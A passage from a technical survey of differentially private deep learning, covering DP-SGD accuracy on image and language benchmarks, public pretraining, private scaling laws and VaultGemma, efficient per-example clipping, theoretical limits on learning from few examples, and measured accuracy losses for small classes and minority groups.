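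*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher accuracy, 83.0% at ε = 1 and 88.2% at ε = 4, but for a weaker kind of protection. Its method randomises the network's output probabilities during training instead of its gradients. It protects the photos but treats their labels as public, whereas DP-SGD protects both. That could suit X-rays whose diagnoses are already known, but it would not protect a patient whose diagnosis is secret.

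On ImageNet, a larger task, Kurakin and colleagues reached only 6.9% accuracy in 2022, at ε = 13.2. De and colleagues raised this to 32.4% at ε = 8, compared with 76.8% for the same network without privacy. *TAN Without a Burn* (2022) reached 39.2% at ε = 8 by choosing settings in simulated runs that needed less computation but kept the noise level of the full run. ImageNet has a thousand classes with only about 1,300 photos each, compared with 5,000 per class in CIFAR-10.

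Small improvements in this field are easy to misread, because privacy noise makes results vary more between runs and private training is too slow to repeat often. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* reproduced the original results of all 11 methods it tested, but only seven delivered their full gains on other datasets or networks. Some of the other four had published results from a single run.

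### What public pretraining adds

Accuracy is much higher if a developer first trains the network on public data without privacy and then fine-tunes it with DP-SGD. These are the best results De and colleagues obtained at each ε. JFT-4B is Google's internal collection of four billion labelled images.

| Private data | Pretraining data | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 56.8% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
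| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 70.3% | 74.7% | 79.2% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet | none | – | – | – | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | 84.4% | 85.6% | 86.0% | 86.7% |

The ImageNet result at ε = 8 is only 1.8 percentage points below that of the same pretrained network fine-tuned without privacy. Later results are slightly better. Bu and colleagues reached 96.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, and *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) reached 97.0% at ε = 8. On ImageNet, *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports 88.5% at ε = 8.

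Pretraining helps because the network learns to turn photos into useful features, such as shapes and textures, before training on any private data. The private stage may then only have to train a final layer that maps these features to classes, which takes fewer updates and exposes far fewer weights to the noise. If the rest of the network stays fixed, the developer can also compute each photo's features once and store them, which made it practical for De and colleagues to use batches of 262,144.

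In a position paper, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini objected to treating web data as free of privacy concerns. People may have posted their data for a limited audience, or someone else may have posted it without their permission. ε covers only the fine-tuning data. *VaultGemma* makes the same point about language models, which may memorise personal details during pretraining and still reproduce them after private fine-tuning. Calling such a model "private" is misleading unless the developer says which data the guarantee covers.

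Public and private data can also be hard to keep separate. De and colleagues removed copies of ImageNet photos from their pretraining data, because a photo that appears in both sets gets no protection from private fine-tuning. In an earlier version of their work, they had removed copies of the test photos but missed copies of the training photos. Several results improved after they corrected this, so the duplicates had apparently not inflated the scores. The improvement probably occurred because the cleaning also removed low-quality images.

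Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also argued that the usual benchmarks exaggerate the benefit of pretraining. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both mostly contain everyday objects, while a hospital's scans may not resemble anything in the public data. Tramèr and Kamath later helped test this on chest X-rays and photos of the retina in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026). The scores below are areas under the curve, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

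| Retina photos | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network without public data | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Network pretrained on ImageNet | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

Pretraining on everyday photos thus helped considerably with retinas, especially at the larger ε. On chest X-rays it made little difference under tight privacy. At ε = 1, a network with hand-designed filters and no public data scored 78.2%, and one pretrained on ImageNet scored 78.5%. At ε = 3, after further tuning, the hand-designed filters reached 82.2%, while the best classifier built on features learned from two billion web images reached 82.0%. Pretrained networks scored higher only at larger ε. The techniques that De and colleagues found very useful on CIFAR-10 also gave mixed results. Training on several altered copies of each image mostly helped with X-rays but not with retinas.

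These results support the criticism of the benchmarks, but they don't show that public data is useless for medical images. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* reached 93.1% accuracy on tissue images at ε = 10 using a network pretrained on public data, two points above the previous private record. Developers need to test the benefit of public data on data like their own, because a gain of 38 points on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of a similar gain on a hospital's scans.

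Neither result resolves the objection about consent, which requires different pretraining data or private pretraining. *ViP* (2023) pretrained an image model with DP-SGD on 233 million web images at ε = 8, then fine-tuned it privately on ImageNet, also at ε = 8. The model reached 50.3% accuracy, 11 percentage points above the best network trained privately on ImageNet alone, but far below the results with public pretraining.

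### How private language models scale

Private pretraining has been harder for language models, because they need so much computation even without privacy. A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it for a larger model, larger batches or more updates. To find the best split, McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights.

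Testing every combination of ε, dataset size and batch size would have required far too much computation. The researchers instead kept the batch size at 1,024, trained with 18 levels of noise and recorded how the loss fell during each run. They then used a privacy accountant to work out which combinations of ε, dataset size, batch size and number of updates would have produced each noise level, so each run gave results for many combinations. This method assumes that batch size affects the loss only through σ/B, the ratio of noise to batch size. Larger batches also reduce the ordinary variation between batches, so the method may understate their benefit.

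The best private models were much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With 100 million people each contributing one sequence of text and a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model had about 100 million weights, while the best ordinary model would have about 10 billion. The computation saved on model size goes into processing more text. A common rule for ordinary training, from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), is about 20 tokens of text per weight. For ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per weight, counting repeated passes over the same text.

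Extra computation also stops helping much sooner. With the same 100 million contributors and ε = 1, the loss barely improved beyond about 10²⁰ operations, and the best model at that point had 114 million weights. To improve further, a developer eventually has to collect more data or accept a larger ε. Even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best balance between text and model size was closer to the balance at ε = 1 than to the one for ordinary training.

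Choosing the right balance saves a lot of computation. Using data from ten million people, McKenna and colleagues compared their recommended settings with three plausible alternatives at 10¹⁹ operations. Their settings matched the best alternative with a fifth of the computation. The worst alternative used the large model that the rule for ordinary training would suggest. At most values of ε, its batches of about 1,300 were too small to overcome the noise.

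### VaultGemma

Google used a refined version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, which at its release in 2025 was the largest openly released language model trained privately from the start. Google trained it for 100,000 updates on the same 13 trillion tokens as the non-private Gemma 2 27B, with an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 per sequence. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

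VaultGemma's training run processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over the data. That is 53,000 tokens per weight, in the middle of the range that McKenna and colleagues recommend. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the run took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Under the 20-token rule, the same number of operations would train an ordinary model with about 50 billion weights. The developers also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens so that they could use larger batches.

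They compared VaultGemma with the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size and with GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-weight model that OpenAI released in 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

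VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 on all four, with the largest gap on factual questions, and trails it by 7 to 12 points on three other benchmarks. Some of this gap is unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma used the older architecture and training methods of Gemma 2. The developers describe its performance as similar to that of GPT-2, and so to that of nonprivate models from about five years earlier. This is slightly generous, because VaultGemma beats GPT-2 on only three of the six benchmarks they share, two of them by less than a point, and trails it by 13 points on one of the others. GPT-2 also trained on a tiny fraction as much text.

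### Why private training is slow

Ordinary training adds up the losses in a batch and uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the network layer by layer, to compute the gradient of the total without computing each example's gradient separately. DP-SGD must compute the length of every example's gradient before clipping. The simplest way is to store all the gradients, which in a model with a billion weights takes about 4 GB per example at four bytes per weight. A batch of 1,000 would take 4,000 GB, far more than any single processor holds.

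Developers can process a large batch in small groups, clip the gradients in each group and add them to a running sum. Memory use then depends on the size of the group. VaultGemma's developers used 2,048 chips, each of which handled four sequences at a time, and repeated this 64 times for every update. Working in groups solves the memory problem, but training is still slow. De and colleagues found that one update of a 50-layer image network took about nine times as long with DP-SGD. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* puts the usual slowdown at 10 to 30 times, although Subramani and colleagues (2020) reduced it to about 1.5 times with better software.

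*Ghost clipping* finds the length of each gradient without building the gradient. Take a linear layer, which multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. Backpropagation gives the gradient g of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to W is the matrix $g x^{\top}$, whose entries are all the products of an entry of g and an entry of x. Its length is therefore

$$\lVert g x^{\top}\rVert=\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert .$$

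If x = (3, 4) and g = (1, 2), multiplying each entry of x by each entry of g gives a matrix with the entries 3, 4, 6 and 8. Their squares add up to 125, so the matrix has length √125, which equals the length of x (5) times the length of g (√5). The code can therefore compute the length from the two vectors without building the matrix. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that means using two vectors of 4,096 numbers each instead of a matrix of 16.8 million. Ian Goodfellow described this shortcut in 2015.

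In a language model, the layer processes every token in a sequence, and the gradient is the sum of one such matrix per token. The length of a sum depends on how far the matrices point in the same direction, so the formula has to compare every pair of tokens s and t:

$$\Big\lVert\sum_t g_t x_t^{\top}\Big\rVert^2=\sum_{s,t}(x_s\cdot x_t)(g_s\cdot g_t).$$

Li and colleagues used this version in 2022 to fine-tune large language models. It requires two tables, each with one entry per pair of tokens. For a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the tables hold 2.1 million numbers in total, an eighth as many as the gradient matrix in the example. At 4,096 tokens they hold 33.6 million, so building the gradient would take less memory. Efficient software uses whichever method needs less memory for each layer.

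The code adds up the squared lengths from all the layers to calculate how much to shrink each example's gradient. It then multiplies each example's loss by that factor and runs a second backward pass on the total, which gives the sum of the clipped gradients. *Book-keeping*, a method from Bu and colleagues (2023), avoids most of this extra work. It saves every layer's g from the first pass, which takes some additional memory, then multiplies each g by its clipping factor and combines it with x to get the clipped sum.

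*FlashDP* (2025) reduces the time spent moving data in and out of memory by computing, measuring and clipping a layer's gradients in a single GPU operation. On four A100 GPUs, it pretrained a 13-billion-weight Llama model at 90% of the speed of ordinary training. It clips each layer separately, so its accuracy may differ from that of clipping the whole gradient to a single threshold.

These methods reduce the computation needed for each example, but private training still has to process far more examples. When De and colleagues fine-tuned with large batches, they made about 800 passes over ImageNet, many more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. For developers with less computing power, they recommend a moderate batch size, such as 2,048 on CIFAR-10, which reduces accuracy somewhat but requires far fewer passes.

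## Why private training cannot learn much from a few examples

Larger batches and more computation help a private model learn what many records have in common, but they help much less with a class that has only a few examples. Part of the reason follows from the definition of differential privacy. If removing any one record barely changes the trained network, removing a handful can't change it very much either. So if a class has only a handful of examples, a network trained without them must label that class almost as well as a network trained with them, which means the network trained with them can't have learned much from them.

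### A ceiling on what k examples can teach

Take a test image from a class with k training examples. Let p be the probability that a network trained without those examples labels the image correctly, and p′ the probability for a network trained with them. The networks that label this image correctly form one of the sets S in the definition, so group privacy gives

$$p'\le e^{k\varepsilon}p+\delta_k ,$$

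where δₖ is the larger δ for a group of k. Suppose p is 1%, as for a random guess among 100 classes. In the example run from the accounting section (q = 0.01, σ = 4, 10,000 steps), ε is about 0.95, and four examples could raise the probability to at most 45%. For five examples the bound exceeds 100%, and the companion bound based on missed members still allows 99%.

Gaussian differential privacy gives a much tighter limit. Imagine an attacker who guesses that the class was in the training data whenever the network labels the test image correctly. This attack has a true positive rate of p′ and a false positive rate of p, so the limit on detecting a group of k records is also a limit on learning from them:

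$$p'\le\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+k\mu\big).$$

With μ = 0.25, as in the example run, and p = 1%, the two methods give these ceilings.

| Examples of the class | From ε = 0.95 and δ = 10⁻⁵ | From μ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 45% | 9.2% |
| 8 | 99.95% | 37% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The right-hand column is an estimate because this μ comes from the central limit approximation. The formula also holds if p and p′ are average accuracies over the whole class, because the curve of p′ against p is concave.

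The ceiling limits what the k examples add, so a class that the network could recognise half the time without them may reach up to 84% with four examples. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so at a given μ, a class with four examples has the same ceiling among 60,000 records as among 60 million. Collecting more data about other classes raises the ceiling only if that data makes the rare class easier to guess.

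With weaker privacy, this limit soon stops mattering. At σ = 1, where the example run has μ = 1.31 and ε of about 6, two examples could raise the probability from 1% to 62%, and three could raise it to 95%. If a model trained at a large ε does badly on a class with 20 examples, this limit is not the reason.

### The same quantity in the training step

The product kμ also comes out of the arithmetic of DP-SGD. Suppose the gradients of all k examples have length C after clipping and point in the same direction at every step. As in the earlier calculation for one record, each example enters about qT batches, while the noise in that direction builds up to a standard deviation of σC√T. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

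$$\frac{kqTC}{\sigma C\sqrt T}=\frac{kq\sqrt T}{\sigma},$$

which is k times the simple approximation for μ. The clipping norm and the learning rate both cancel. In the example run, four examples contribute 400C against noise of 400C, so the ratio is 1. A class with 6,000 examples in the same run would have a ratio of 1,500.

Real training falls short of this ideal. Photos of one class produce gradients that point in partly different directions, and an example's gradient usually shrinks as the network learns it. Examples of other classes may push the same weights the opposite way, and later steps may undo earlier ones. The calculation also treats the network's answer as depending on one direction, but noise in many other weights also affects it.

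Private classifiers can fall far short of the accuracy ceiling. The private CIFAR-100 classifier that Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues trained on ten photos per class reached only 11% accuracy at ε = 2. That ε corresponds to a μ of about 0.5 or more, for which the ceiling with ten examples is above 99%. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't rule out much higher accuracy, which a better algorithm or better features might achieve. With four examples, however, no algorithm with a guarantee of μ = 0.25 could exceed about 9%.

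### Feldman's long-tail argument

This limit lowers accuracy when accuracy depends on a few examples. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued from four premises that this is often the case.

1. Each class is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. Their frequencies have a long tail, so in a dataset of n examples many subpopulations appear exactly once.
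2. A learner can't reliably label a subpopulation before it has seen an example, but one labelled example helps it with the rest of that subpopulation.
3. The learner doesn't know how common each subpopulation is. An example that appears once may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n, which is likely to matter in testing, or from one so rare that it will hardly ever appear again.
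4. The test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so they include subpopulations that training covered only once.

A learner that ignores single examples to avoid the useless ones therefore loses the useful ones as well. Let τ₁ be the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared once in the training data:

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

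where α is a frequency drawn from the learner's prior. Feldman proves that a learner's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ₁ times the expected number of single examples that it labels wrongly. These are training examples, so labelling them correctly usually means having memorised their labels.

He illustrates this with a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten classes and the learner guesses on these examples, its error is about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of about 15%.

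A private learner can't fit many of these labels. Feldman shows that its chance of fitting one is at most $e^{\varepsilon}p+\delta$, where p is the chance of guessing the label from the rest of the data. With ten equally likely labels, this bound is about 60% at ε = 1.8, and above ε = 2.3 it exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. The Gaussian limit is again stronger. At μ = 0.25, the learner can fit at most 15% of the single examples, so it loses at least 6.8 of those 7 points.

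Privacy also adds more error for some groups than for others. In another of Feldman's calculations, two groups each contain 5,000 subpopulations, but one has 50,000 examples and the other 10,000. At ε = 1.8, privacy adds at least 1.5 points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. He suggests that a developer could even out the added error by using a different privacy parameter for each group, which would give the smaller group better accuracy but weaker protection.

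The third premise is essential. If no subpopulation had a frequency near 1/n, nearly every example that was the only one from its subpopulation would come from a subpopulation too rare to matter, and ignoring all such examples would barely increase the error. The argument works only if subpopulation frequencies fall off gradually, as they do in a Zipf distribution.

### How much real networks depend on single examples

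Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of ordinary networks on random 70% samples of standard image datasets. For each training image, they compared how often networks trained with and without it labelled it correctly. The difference is the image's memorisation score. They measured its influence on a test image by comparing how often the same two groups of networks labelled the test image correctly.

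About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The researchers also looked for test images that a model was at least 15 percentage points more likely to label correctly when its training data included one particular memorised image from the same class.

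| Dataset | Test images influenced | Influenced by only one training image |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33 (0.3%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 888 (8.9%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,462 (2.9%) | 1,298 |

On CIFAR-100, they then removed the influential training images, at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 influenced test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall drop. As the theory predicts, each removed image had helped the model classify a few similar test images and almost nothing else.

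Some of those look-alikes are artefacts. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 made up less than a fifth of the total, and almost all of them were near-duplicates or photos from the same session. The overall effect is also modest. Private training from scratch lowers accuracy on the easier CIFAR-10 by about 14 points at ε = 8, so losing influential single examples probably explains only a small part of the gap.

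There is less evidence for text. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes the first direct test of the theory on language tasks, and later work cites its results as support. Feldman's model may also underestimate the benefit of memorisation, because each example in it helps only its own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

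### Why the irrelevant details come along too

Feldman's theorem concerns memorizing labels, which may not be sensitive; a bird's species, for example, is seldom secret. More worryingly, *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves that in some simple learning problems, any learner close to the best possible accuracy must store nearly everything about many of its individual examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

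In a rough version of one of their problems, each example is a string of 10,000 bits. Every class fixes the values of about 300 positions, and the other 9,700 are random. A learner that has seen one example of a class can't tell which positions are fixed, but it can still recognise a new member by counting matching bits. Two members of the same class agree on about 5,150 positions and unrelated strings on about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so the gap is three standard deviations. If the learner keeps only a tenth of the bits to save space or protect privacy, the gap shrinks to about one standard deviation, and it makes many more mistakes. To stay accurate, it has to store thousands of random bits, which could just as well be someone's personal details.

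The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which greatly simplifies real text and images. They also show how much information the model contains, but not that an attacker could extract it efficiently. Brown and colleagues did recover single examples from logistic regression and small neural networks, but those models were trained on synthetic data from this kind of problem.

A few more examples reduce the need to memorise. With a second example, the learner can discard every position where the two differ, which removes about half of the irrelevant ones. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) proves that the irrelevant information a learner must store in this problem falls roughly as $d/4^{k}$, where d is the number of bits and k is the number of examples of the class. For classes that form bell-shaped clusters,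 which may be closer to how networks represent images, it falls only as d/k, so ten examples still require about a tenth as much memorisation as one.

### Do the premises hold?

The second premise may not hold after public pretraining. A network that has learned from public photos to recognize birds may label a new species as a bird without any private example of it. Pretraining raises p in the ceiling, but it can't raise kμ. It can also bring a model closer to the ceiling by aligning the gradients of a class's examples and reducing the number of weights exposed to noise. It can't help with arbitrary facts, such as which of two drugs a particular patient received, because nothing in public data predicts them.

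Feldman and Zhang trained only a final layer on features from a network that had already been trained on all the same CIFAR-100 images. They found just 38 images with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. Tobaben and colleagues cite this work as evidence that fine-tuning greatly reduces memorisation, but the features already contained the memorised labels. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens before the final layer. Testing the effect of public pretraining would require features from a network that had not been trained on the private images.

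The high accuracy of private fine-tuning on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 is better evidence that pretraining can supply much of the missing knowledge, at least for everyday objects. In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) pretrained networks on upright images and privately fine-tuned them on rotated ones to see what happens when the private data look different. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a standard 18-layer network fell from 91% with no rotation to 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. Fine-tuning without privacy might also do worse on rotated images, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

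The first premise, about the length of the tail, is harder to test. Feldman points to SUN, a collection of labelled scenes in which both the object classes and the different views of one object have long-tailed frequencies, and to datasets with more than 10,000 fine-grained labels. But which subpopulations matter depends on how the network represents the data, so nobody can simply count them. The estimated loss of accuracy depends heavily on their number. For 50,000 examples at ε = 1.8, it is at least 1.5 points with 5,000 subpopulations and at least 3.1 with 25,000. Feldman and Zhang's results also vary widely, from 0.3% of test images on MNIST to 8.9% on CIFAR-100. According to a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far the theoretical settings generalise to more typical datasets.

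### How clipping and noise suppress rare features

The results so far apply to any private learner. Two analyses from 2026 focus on DP-SGD, using it to train a small two-layer convolutional network whose second layer is fixed. In both, each input has two patches, one containing a feature that identifies the class and the other containing random background.

Xu and Chen give each class a common feature and a rare one, and bound the test loss for each. The upper bound includes an error from privacy that doesn't vanish with longer training. If we translate their symbols into those used above, this error is proportional to

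$$\frac{\sigma}{kq}\Big(1+\frac{v}{u}\Big),$$

where k is the number of examples with that feature, u is the feature's length and v is the typical length of the background. The first factor is the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio for a single step. Halving the number of examples therefore doubles the error. The second factor covers faint features. Clipping shortens the whole gradient, so if most of its length comes from the background, little of the feature survives. A rare feature that is also faint suffers from both.

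Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the expected loss, which likewise rises as a feature becomes rarer or fainter. An upper bound alone can't show that a group does worse. Their proofs require features at right angles, batches that contain at least a fixed fraction of the dataset, features that are large compared with the noise, and a network that is never perfectly confident.

They tested the effect of class size on MNIST at ε = 3 by varying the number of training images of the digit 5 while keeping 3,000 of every other digit. Accuracy on the 5s was 97% with 3,000 examples, 93% with 500 and 71% with 100. To make features fainter, they shrank the images inside a plain border. When the border took up 75% of the image, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10. Both results fit the theory, but ordinary networks can also be less accurate when images are scarce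 or tiny, so without a comparison it is unclear how much of each drop is due to privacy.

In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the pattern in the background patch depends on the class, so a network that memorises the backgrounds of unusual training images can recognise other unusual images of that class. The analysis tracks how closely the weights line up with one training image's background. Without privacy, this alignment grows a little at each step until the network classifies the image confidently. Clipping makes each increase smaller, and the added noise has no preferred direction, so it can cancel the accumulated alignment. If the noise is strong enough, even very distinctive backgrounds no longer improve the error bound.

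Zhang and colleagues conclude that private training hurts accuracy more on unusual images than on typical ones. Their theorem doesn't prove this, because it compares only upper bounds on the two error rates. Their experiments, all at ε = 8, give more direct evidence. On synthetic data, an ordinary network learned the features and the backgrounds to a similar degree, while the private network's alignment with the backgrounds was far weaker and sometimes negative.

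They ranked MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images by how much each one added to the variation within its class, and treated the highest-ranked as the long tail. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on unusual and typical images, but private networks did clearly worse on the unusual ones. This makes it less likely that the unusual images were simply harder for any network. The ranking is only a stand-in for rarity, though, since an image can add a lot of variation to its class without belonging to a rare subpopulation.

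## Measured losses on small classes, minority groups and rare facts

### Learning from a few photos per class

The theoretical ceiling matters only when a class has a handful of examples, but in practice private classifiers perform poorly even with many more. Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues tested this by varying the number of *shots*, or training examples per class, from 1 to 500. They used DP-SGD, at ε between 1 and 8, to fine-tune two image networks pretrained on public photos, a ResNet with 23.5 million weights and a vision transformer with 85.8 million. In each setting they compared training every weight, only the final layer, and the final layer plus FiLM adapters. The table shows the ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adapters, where guessing gives 10%.

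| Photos per class | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 13.3% | 17.1% | 48.1% |
| 5 | 18.8% | 21.0% | 40.1% | 79.4% |
| 10 | 21.4% | 31.7% | 67.0% | 86.5% |
| 25 | 45.6% | 63.4% | 80.9% | 91.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 86.9% | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| 250 | 89.6% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| 500 | 92.4% | 93.6% | 94.7% | 95.8% |

With ten photos per class, the private network labeled about one photo in five correctly at ε = 1, while the non-private one labeled more than four in five. The larger vision transformer needed less data, passing 90% accuracy at ε = 1 with 100 photos per class, or 2% of CIFAR-10's training set.

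CIFAR-10 is an easy test because the pretraining photos show similar objects. The researchers measured how far a new task departs from pretraining by comparing non-private training of the whole network with non-private training of the final layer alone. Training only the final layer lowered accuracy by 1% on CIFAR-10, 8% on CIFAR-100 and 53% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On SVHN, the private transformer reached just over 20% accuracy with 100 photos per class at ε = 2, and with 500 it was still well below non-private training.

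The researchers also estimated that, to match ordinary training on 5 or 10 photos per class, private training needs 4 to 8 times as many photos at ε = 8 and 20 to 35 times as many at ε = 1, depending on which weights they trained. The table shows a similar pattern: five photos per class yield 79.4% without privacy, and matching that takes roughly 23 photos per class at ε = 8 and 115 at ε = 1.

The difference between the two multipliers is explained by the signal-to-noise ratio from the previous section, which is kμ for k examples. At the values of δ used here, μ is about five times as large at ε = 8 as at ε = 1, so keeping kμ the same should take about five times as many examples at ε = 1. The average multipliers were about 30 at ε = 1 and 6 at ε = 8. They were similar on easy and hard datasets, but on a hard dataset, a private model that matches ordinary training on ten photos may still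 have low accuracy.

These multipliers are probably too low for a careful deployment. Tobaben and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of records, which is 1% for ten photos in each of ten classes. A smaller, safer δ would require more noise, and so more photos. Their ε also excludes the privacy loss from hyperparameter tuning.

At small ε, the private networks did about as badly on their training photos as on new ones, so overfitting did not cause their failure. Ordinary networks labelled nearly all their training photos correctly, however few there were.

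### One small class in a large dataset

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) cut the number of 8s in the MNIST digits to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each other digit. A network trained without differential privacy labelled 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s correctly. With differential privacy at ε = 6.23, those figures fell to 77% and 98%.

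The network labelled 93% of 8s correctly with either clipping or noise alone, but only 77% with both.

Gradient lengths suggest why the private network did badly on 8s. A batch of 256 contained two or three 8s and about 28 of each other digit. In ordinary training, the 8s partly made up for this because their average gradient was longer at first, 12 compared with less than 3 for the other digits. Clipping each gradient to length 1 removed that advantage. In the private run, the average gradient for the 8s before clipping reached 170 and was still 110 at the end, while for common digits it fell from 23 to 11. The network was still getting the 8s badly wrong, but each 8 could move the weights no further than any other digit could. These small contributions could still add up without noise, but they were too weak to correct the errors when noise was added.

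The privacy guarantee didn't require this loss. The run's settings imply a μ of about 1, at which the ceiling for even ten examples is close to 100%. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that group privacy is too weak a limit to explain the gaps seen in practice. Better training might therefore recover much of what a class of this size loses. A class of 50 images is harder, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's private network could not learn the 8s at all from that many at any ε below 10.

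Longer training didn't close the gap either. Larger batches narrowed it, but the researchers did not add noise to compensate, so ε rose.

### Size, difficulty and clipping

Small classes often have large gradients because the network predicts them badly, but a difficult class of any size can have them too. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a private classifier of plants and animals at ε = 4.67 and found that accuracy fell sharply in most of the small classes and hardly at all in the large ones. Reptiles were an exception. They had relatively few photos, but both the private and the ordinary network recognised them well.

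A larger group can also lose more accuracy than smaller ones, so collecting equal numbers from every group doesn't guarantee equal losses. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which the largest group lost more accuracy because its data were more complex and its gradients larger. Classes of equal size can differ in difficulty. For example, Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing photos, has equal numbers in every class, but classifiers regularly confuse its shirts, pullovers and coats.

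Researchers disagree about which effect of clipping causes these losses. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov emphasise that clipping shortens the gradients of rare examples. Esipova and colleagues (2022), as reviewed by Demelius and colleagues, blame the change in the direction of the average gradient. The two effects usually occur together, because clipping changes the average's direction by shortening some gradients much more than others.

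### Demographic groups

In the same 2019 study, researchers trained a network to classify gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Private training reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. They also classified the sentiment of 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. At ε = 3.87 and 8.99, private models were almost perfect on the standard American English tweets but lost much more accuracy than an ordinary model on the African-American English ones.

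The tweet result is weaker evidence than it looks. To make private training feasible, the researchers gave 90% of the tweets an emoji that revealed both the sentiment and the dialect. The private models may mainly have failed to learn the rarer emoji.

*Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) used hospital data from about 22,000 intensive-care stays and 112,000 chest X-rays. It measured performance by area under the curve (AUC), on which guessing scores 50%. The table gives results for logistic regression on the intensive-care records and a pretrained deep network on the X-rays.

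| Prediction | No privacy | Private | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 82% | 60% | 3.54 |
| Stay longer than three days | 69% | 60% | 3.54 |
| Need for drugs to raise blood pressure | 90% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Disease on chest X-ray (average of 14 labels) | 84% | 49% | 0.84 |

At the same ε, predictions of death lost 22 points, compared with 9 for predictions of a long stay. Far fewer patients died than stayed longer than three days, so the difference is consistent with rare outcomes losing the most. A deep network's predictions of death fell even further, from 79% to 53%.

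But the gaps between ethnic groups did not grow significantly. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to the overall loss of accuracy, since a model that is close to guessing performs almost equally badly for everyone. They also used influence functions, which estimate how much each training record affects a prediction. With private training, the records of Black patients lost much of their helpful influence on predictions for other Black patients, which a standard comparison of error rates would have missed.

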